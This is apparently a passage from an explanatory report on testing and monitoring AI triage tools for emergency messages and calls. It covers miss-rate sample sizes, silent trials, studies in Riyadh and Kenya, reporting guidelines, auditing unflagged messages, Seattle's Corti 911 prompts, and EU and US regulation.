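The required sample size applies to each group separately. If 10% of the emergencies in a 300-emergency test are in Spanish, a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate for Spanish speakers is below about 10%. Showing a miss rate below 1% for each of five languages would take 1,500 emergencies, 300 in each. Few services have that many. Those that don't should at least publish the number of emergencies tested in each group and have people keep checking messages from groups with too little evidence.

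### Changing one thing at a time

A stress test takes messages whose correct label is known and changes one detail that should, or should not, affect the label. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models changed their triage advice when the patient's text varied in medically irrelevant ways. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested emergency triage with missing data and checked for bias by changing the patient's stated characteristics.

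Tools should be tested separately on messages that leave out important facts. Hua and colleagues found that prompted models were right 66.9% of the time on CARE-Bench when the patient had given enough information, and about half as often when something was missing. A service can remove one crucial fact from each of its test emergencies and check whether the tool asks for it, sends the message to a person or wrongly reassures the patient.

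A test can also present the facts in stages, as a caller would. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six models this way. At each stage, they had to choose an urgency level or wait for more of the conversation. The models chose earlier than expert clinicians and did worse. As the conversation went on, their performance levelled off and the probability they gave to the correct level fell. A test on completed records would not reveal this weakness, because the model receives everything at once.

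The service should also test several wordings of the instructions to the model, including the exact format that its software will use, because rewording a prompt or changing the answer format can greatly change the measured miss rate. It should run each message several times. Repeat runs add no new emergencies to the test, but they reduce the effect of random variation in the model's answers. For example, a tool that always catches 297 of 300 emergencies, and catches each of the other three half the time, has a one in eight chance of a perfect score in a single run.

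After any update to the model, the prompt or the translation software, the service should run the whole test set again and read every message whose label has changed. Published results go out of date quickly. When Janiszewski and colleagues compared their system with two earlier triage methods, they had to rerun both on GPT-5.2 because the original models had been retired. The test messages should also stay private. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* warns that models train on so much public text that they may already have seen published test cases.

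### Running the tool silently

A silent trial can test local performance, the choice of threshold and the fit with existing systems, among other things, according to *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that such a trial also captures the real mix of cases, which old records may not. But according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, it cannot directly show whether the tool reduces workload or changes decisions, because staff never see the output.

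A service with 10,000 messages a day would collect 15,000 in a day and a half, while a clinic with 100 a day would need five months. One person reading them at 15 seconds each would need about 63 hours, and having a second person label them too would double that. Even at the larger service, the trial should run for weeks and include labelled samples from nights, weekends and busy periods, because a day and a half might contain only one kind of weather.

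*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as precision, but far fewer checked the tool's outputs against the patients' actual conditions at the time. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care. According to mivision, an international collaboration called Project CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader, Associate Professor McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

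A silent trial also creates an ethical problem if the tool flags an emergency that staff have missed. The service could have a clinician outside the usual team quickly review the highest-scoring messages and step in when needed. The tool's output would then affect some patients' care, but its original labels could still be scored.

Staff decisions during the trial provide a fair comparison with current practice. Suppose the service finds 300 emergencies, of which staff missed 42 (14%) and the tool missed 15 (5%):

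| | Tool caught it | Tool missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff caught it | 249 | 9 |
| Staff missed it | 36 | 6 |

The tool's sensitivity is 9 percentage points higher than the staff's, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. If the service accepted only a perfect tool, it would be left with the 42 emergencies its staff missed. But staff also caught nine emergencies that the tool missed, and those callers would be worse off if the tool replaced the staff. The service should read all nine messages before deciding how to use the tool.

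### A live test in Riyadh

Silent trials of language models on emergency calls or patient messages are hard to find. The nearest equivalent is *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). At King Saud Medical City in Riyadh, a physician first triaged each of 138 patients on a five-level scale, where level 1 is the most urgent. A research assistant then gave ChatGPT (GPT-4) a short summary of the patient's history, complaint and vital signs, and asked it for a triage level.

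ChatGPT and the physicians agreed on 85.6% of patients. Of the 62 patients whom physicians placed at level 2, ChatGPT placed four higher and six lower. A senior consultant reviewed 21 patients recorded as disagreements, without knowing either rating, and agreed with ChatGPT on nine. The published tables imply that the consultant agreed with ChatGPT on five of the six patients it had placed lower, so only one was clearly under-triaged.

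That is encouraging, but nobody checked the patients on whom ChatGPT and the physician agreed, so the study could not detect the errors that matter most, emergencies that both had missed. It also excluded patients in cardiac arrest who needed immediate resuscitation. And ChatGPT was given a tidy summary written by a research assistant, whereas a message classifier has to process what a frightened person types.

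In the live study *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026) compared the triage decisions of ChatGPT 4o, Grok 3 and nurses with those of paediatric specialists. This is a better reference than calling in an expert only after a disagreement.

### Staff with and without the tool

The best controlled trial of a language model in routine care took place in 16 clinics in Kenya. It tested advice on diagnosis and treatment, not triage, but it shows what this stage of testing involves. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without the model. They randomised clinicians instead of patients so that clinicians would not apply what they learned from the tool in visits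 without it, which may have been a problem in the Copenhagen dispatcher trial.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the group without it.

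In the trial, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. An almost identical tool had also reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network. But the trial found no clear improvement in patients' health, so better scores for clinicians' work are not enough to show that patients benefit.

The trial also showed that clinicians often did not fully follow the model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert. They rated its advice definitely or mostly safe in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe in 42. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716. A silent trial would have measured the quality of the advice but not how often clinicians followed it.

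Independent reviewers linked none of the 27 hospitalisations and six deaths to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues stress that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. By one estimate, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospitalisations.

A trial of an emergency classifier could be smaller if it counted missed emergencies instead of deaths. Let $p_1$ be the miss rate without the tool and $p_2$ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many emergencies:

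$$n = \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A trial would need about 430 emergencies in each group to detect a fall in the miss rate from 10% to 5%. If 2% of messages are emergencies, that means 43,000 messages in total. Detecting a fall from 5% to 3% would take about 150,000 messages. Randomising staff or shifts instead of messages raises these numbers, because results for messages handled by the same person are related.

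A service can run a short pilot before a full trial. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot in an emergency department, where the system caused no apparent safety problems but staff used it less and less over four weeks. A service that sees use fall like this should find out why before paying for a full trial.

### What to report

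Suppose a tool missed 3 of 450 emergencies in testing (0.7%; 95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.9%). One was a stroke labelled "routine", and two were broken bones classified one level too low. The tool also raised 390 alarms per eight-hour shift. A test report should include all of these details, along with sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at every threshold, calibration at the local base rate, and how well staff perform when using the tool.

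Several guidelines set out what medical AI studies should report. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist with 19 main items and 50 subitems. STARD-AI covers tests of diagnostic accuracy (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). DECIDE-AI covers the first live use by clinicians (*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*), and CONSORT-AI covers controlled trials (*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*).

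| Guideline | Stage it suits | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Past messages, silent trial | How researchers built the data set and tested the AI; bias and fairness |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Any study of a language model | Model version, prompts, thresholds, number of events, results after updates, level of human oversight |
| DECIDE-AI | First live use | Usefulness, safety, how people work with the tool, plans for a larger trial |
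| CONSORT-AI | Controlled trial | How people and AI interact, skills users need, analysis of errors |

TRIPOD-LLM would expose many of the problems described here, because readers could see the exact model, the prompt and the number of emergencies. But it does not cover alarms per shift or, in classification studies, the severity of misses. A tool can also be dangerous even if its study follows every reporting guideline, since these guidelines don't set a maximum miss rate.

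Published studies often omit basic information. None of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* gave its prompts in full, and only one cited the TRIPOD-LLM checklist. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies and found that many omitted details of their data and prompts. Neither review is about triage, but *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) found similar gaps in 27 studies of triage technology. Four of those studies had a pooled AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness, but incomplete reporting of thresholds and calibration made it hard to tell how many patients the tools would miss in practice.

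### The cost of waiting

Testing also does harm if it delays a tool that works. Suppose staff miss 14% of 200 daily emergencies and the tool would halve that. Each month of delay would then leave undetected about 420 emergencies that the tool would have caught. Such benefits are plausible. Taylor and colleagues studied an AI tool that advises triage nurses. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) reports that nurses using it identified critically ill patients more accurately and that patients moved through the department faster. However, *What if AI ran ER triage?* notes that the tool is not a large language model.

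The objection assumes that the tool helps, but the tests are meant to find out whether it does. If the tool raised the miss rate from 14% to 20%, launching it would add 12 missed emergencies a day, and without a test the service might never notice. Too little testing also seems to be more common than too much. Of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

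Much of the delay is avoidable. A large service can prepare its test set while it negotiates the contract, and run the silent trial while it trains staff. It can then introduce the tool on randomly chosen shifts, so that some callers benefit while the trial continues. The amount of evidence needed should also depend on what the tool is allowed to do. If it can only add alarms to those staff raise, the main dangers are that it overloads reviewers and that staff relax because they expect it to catch everything. A service could reasonably start a live trial of such a tool after a few weeks of silent testing. A tool that closes messages without human review needs much stronger evidence, because staff might never see the emergencies it misses.

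## Finding missed emergencies after launch, and what the law requires

Once a tool is in use, staff find its false alarms because somebody opens every flagged message. They seldom look again at messages without a flag, so a service can know precisely what share of flagged messages are real emergencies (precision) but have very little idea what share of real emergencies the tool flags (sensitivity).

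### What Noora's flags can't show

Noora Health's triage system flagged 28,535 of 152,421 queries, and nurses let 82.2% of the flags stand. If the nurses were right, the system caught about 23,456 emergencies. Nurses may notice some emergencies among the 123,886 queries it didn't flag, but the 82.2% figure would be the same whether the system missed 100 emergencies or 10,000.

On the test queries, the system's sensitivity was 0.81. If it were the same in live use, the 23,456 would be 81% of all emergencies, and the number missed would be:

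$$\frac{23{,}456}{0.81} - 23{,}456 \approx 5{,}500$$

That would be 4.4% of the unflagged queries. This is only an illustration. The true number at Noora could be far lower, because the live queries differ from the test queries and clinicians have added rules since the test.

Checking a random sample of unflagged queries would replace the assumption with a measurement. Suppose clinicians read 3,000 of them and found no emergencies. By the $3/n$ rule, at most about 0.1% of unflagged queries would be emergencies, or 124 in total, and the system would have caught at least 99.5% of emergencies. At a minute per query, the reading would take 50 hours. A much smaller sample could test the 5,500 figure. If 4.4% of unflagged queries were emergencies, a random sample of 100 would contain at least one emergency about 99% of the time.

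If the clinicians instead found 30 emergencies among the 3,000, the best estimate would be about 1,240 missed emergencies in total, with a 95% range of roughly 800 to 1,800. Sensitivity would then be about 95%.

That result depends on the accuracy of the clinicians' labels. If they wrongly called 1% of harmless queries emergencies, they would report about 30 missed emergencies in 3,000 queries even if the system had missed none. A second clinician should therefore confirm each apparent miss, if possible by checking hospital records or phoning the patient. Mixing in some flagged queries and hiding the system's label would also help, because the clinicians would then judge independently and see emergencies often enough to stay alert for them.

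### Choosing which unflagged messages to read

In the earlier example, reading a random sample of 200 of the 8,830 unflagged messages each day would find one of the 10 missed emergencies every four or five days. If 8 of the 10 were among the 830 messages that scored just below the threshold, taking 150 of the 200 from that group would find about three every two days.

To estimate the total from this second sample, the service has to weight each emergency it finds. One from just below the threshold counts as 830/150, or about 5.5, and one from the rest counts as 8,000/50, or 160. A single emergency among the low scores can therefore change the estimate a lot, and over a month the estimate would be hardly more precise than one from a plain random sample. Looking near the threshold does turn up more mistakes to learn from, but the service still has to read some low-scoring messages, because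 those include the emergencies that the model confidently dismissed.

### Other ways to find misses

A service can match unflagged messages with later ambulance calls, hospital admissions and deaths, much as the Danish audit traced callers who did not get top priority. This can reveal emergencies that a clinician reading the message would also have missed. But some people become ill only after they write, so a clinician still has to read each matched message. The service also needs permission to link records, and matching leaves out people who recovered at home or went to a hospital outside the system.

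Repeat contacts are easier to track. If someone writes again within a few hours and the second message sets off an alarm, software can send both messages to a reviewer. This works only for people who are able and willing to write again.

Services can also set alerts for unusual changes, such as a sudden rise in messages in one language or in the share of messages that raise an alarm. These alerts can reveal a new kind of disaster or a broken translation step, but they are a poor way to detect missed emergencies. In the example, the classifier raises about 1,170 alarms a day, and that number would typically vary by about 32 either way by chance alone. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%, the service would miss 20 more emergencies a day, but alarms would fall only to about 1,150, a drop smaller than the typical chance variation.

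The random check would do better. With 200 messages a day, it would find an average of 1.6 missed emergencies a week at 95% sensitivity and 4.7 at 85%. Investigating whenever the check found five or more in a week would lead to a needless investigation in about 2% of weeks while sensitivity was still 95%, and would detect a fall to 85% in about half of the weeks after it happened.

Reports from staff, callers and ambulance crews can show how a miss happened, and may arrive sooner than audit results. They can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. A service that makes reporting easier may get more reports even though its tool's accuracy hasn't changed.

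### When to switch the tool off

A service should decide before launch what would make it stop using the tool, and who on each shift can stop it. Reasonable conditions include a sharp rise in misses in the weekly check, an update that makes the tool miss a known emergency it used to catch, and a fault in speech recognition or translation. If the problem affects only one language, staff could classify those messages themselves and keep using the tool for the rest.

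The software should also send a message to a person if the model doesn't answer in time. A program that treats a missing answer as "no alarm" would dismiss every emergency that arrived during an outage.

The manual fallback needs enough staff to read every message. At 15 seconds each, reading all 10,000 messages takes about 42 staff hours a day, compared with about 5 for the 1,170 alarms. A service that has cut its staff because the tool saves time may no longer be able to work without it. The service can test this by switching the tool off for a few hours and measuring how long messages wait, first on a quiet day and later on a busy one with extra staff on call.

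### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

Seattle's fire department has used software from the Danish company Corti to monitor 911 medical calls since December 2023. When a call seems suitable for a nurse line, the software shows the dispatcher a message, as Beekman reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026). American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor, manages the line. The nurses work at a call centre in Texas and can offer callers with minor problems a telemedicine appointment or refer them to a community clinic. Callers who turn out to need an ambulance may wait hours for one, because the city's usual response time standards do not apply.

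The alerts in the Copenhagen trial warned of cardiac arrest, so a false one might send an unneeded ambulance. In Seattle, a wrong prompt could delay an ambulance for someone who needs it, so the errors that matter most are among the calls that dispatchers send to the nurse line.

The department has little evidence about those errors. In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department has since corrected this to 32%. Even if the prompts caused all of the increase, some of the extra referrals could have been wrong. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but they did not. He nevertheless told a 2025 symposium that the department had validated the system and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. Assistant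 Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the department had no metrics to share on whether the AI improves outcomes for callers.

Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September 2026 that his department had too few crews for a rapidly rising number of calls, and that dispatchers make the final decision. But he acknowledged that the department does not track calls after they go to the nurse line, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed the dispatchers' role and said that people must stay involved from end to end. City officials were considering whether to track ambulance waits, FireRescue1 reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). Tracking waits would measure delays, but the city would need medical records to find out which callers should never have gone to the nurse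 line.

A Corti spokesperson told Beekman that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols, and that Corti only supports their judgement. Lombard said dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. These safeguards matter because a dispatcher has heard the caller and may have good reasons to disagree. But automation bias can affect even people who are free to disagree, and without tracking, the department can't tell how often dispatchers accept a wrong prompt.

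In 2019, a technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the fire department that AI could make unfair decisions about emergency calls. The officer recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but these "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The officer's memo warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race, FireRescue1 reported, and experts have called on the department to suspend the tool until it completes a public evaluation.

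The warning about accents and disabilities fits how Scoggins described the tool. According to EMS1, the chief told the council that the prompts depend on the caller's words and on "the pace, the tone, the tenor". A caller with a speech disability may speak slowly or flatly in any situation. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 points out that speech software does not work equally well for everyone, so a service has to test it on each accent, age group and disability it is likely to encounter. This does not establish that Seattle's tool is biased. The department could check by comparing referrals and later outcomes across groups, but it would have to track the calls first.

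The department never told callers that AI was analysing their calls, although its work with Corti had been reported publicly. A 2021 press release on Business Wire, *Seattle Fire Department Launches Corti Triage*, announced that dispatchers were using the company's triage software, and The Urbanist mentioned the department's tests of Corti in an article on the city's AI pilots. The live prompts did not go through a public review, and the city had not assessed them under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of some technologies that observe or analyse people. Lombard told Beekman that the department would be open about its use of AI from then on.

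The Seattle Fire Department has since published a *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* for a different Corti product, which transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. Under the assessment, crews tell patients about the transcription, and patients can refuse it. Crews also check the transcript and the medical details that a language model extracts from it. The assessment does not cover the 911 prompts, which carry a greater risk because they can affect whether an ambulance comes.

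Reports of harm in Seattle also need checking. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links the tool to at least one wrongful death lawsuit. Beekman describes a lawsuit over the death of Pamela Hogan, who waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being sent to the nurse line. But Hogan called in 2022, before the live prompts began, so her death is evidence of the danger of a wrong referral and not of an error by the AI.

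### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, or triage emergency patients. A tool like Seattle's would probably count as high-risk if a European service used it. It is less clear whether software that sorts a clinic's ordinary inbox would, because most of those patients are not seeking emergency care. The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, which might include plain transcription.

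Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their makers must state the accuracy and how they measured it. The article sets no maximum miss rate and does not require makers to report sensitivity. A maker could therefore give only overall accuracy, which can be high even if the system misses most emergencies.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article specifically mentions automation bias, but it does not state how many of the system's errors these people should catch, or whether anyone must read the messages the system did not flag.

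Other articles would help with audits by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which would give them time to sample old messages. These organisations must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them, and public bodies must assess its effects on people's rights before they first use it. Makers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone may have died as a result. But a missed emergency that nobody discovers won't be reported, so random checks are still needed.

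The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, both backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems on this list.

### Federal rules in the United States

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum on AI that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who oversee them and provide a fail-safe. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although officials can grant waivers.

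The memorandum does not set a miss rate or specify how to look for misses. It also applies only to federal agencies, so a city's 911 centre does not have to follow it. Even if the centre did have to, the city might argue that a prompt is not a "principal basis" for the decision when a dispatcher has the final word. Data on how often dispatchers follow the prompts would help settle that argument.

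The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress has exempted software that gives recommendations to health professionals if they can independently review the basis for those recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 but kept its position that software for time-critical decisions generally falls outside this exemption, because a professional may have no time for such a review. A program that warns of cardiac arrest during a call could therefore count as a medical device. The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, because it applies only to tools for professionals.

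The guidance does not define "time-critical" in minutes or set a maximum miss rate for emergency triage. It is also unclear whether every 911 dispatcher counts as a health professional, since many have no clinical licence. The guidance is the FDA's non-binding interpretation of the law, so a company unsure about its product would have to ask the agency.

### Standards for emergency call centres

Professional bodies set more specific targets, though mostly for speed. Under a standard from NENA, the American association for 911 professionals, centres should answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. There is no comparable limit on the share of emergencies that a centre may fail to recognise, whether a person or a program sorts the calls.

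A 2015 quality standard from NENA and APCO, another association of emergency communications staff, recommends that centres review at least 2% of their calls. For a service with 10,000 messages a day, that is 200 a day, the same number as in the random check described above. But the standard is older than these tools and doesn't require centres to include calls that software has cleared, so a centre could follow it by reviewing only calls that people handled and learn nothing about what its software had missed.
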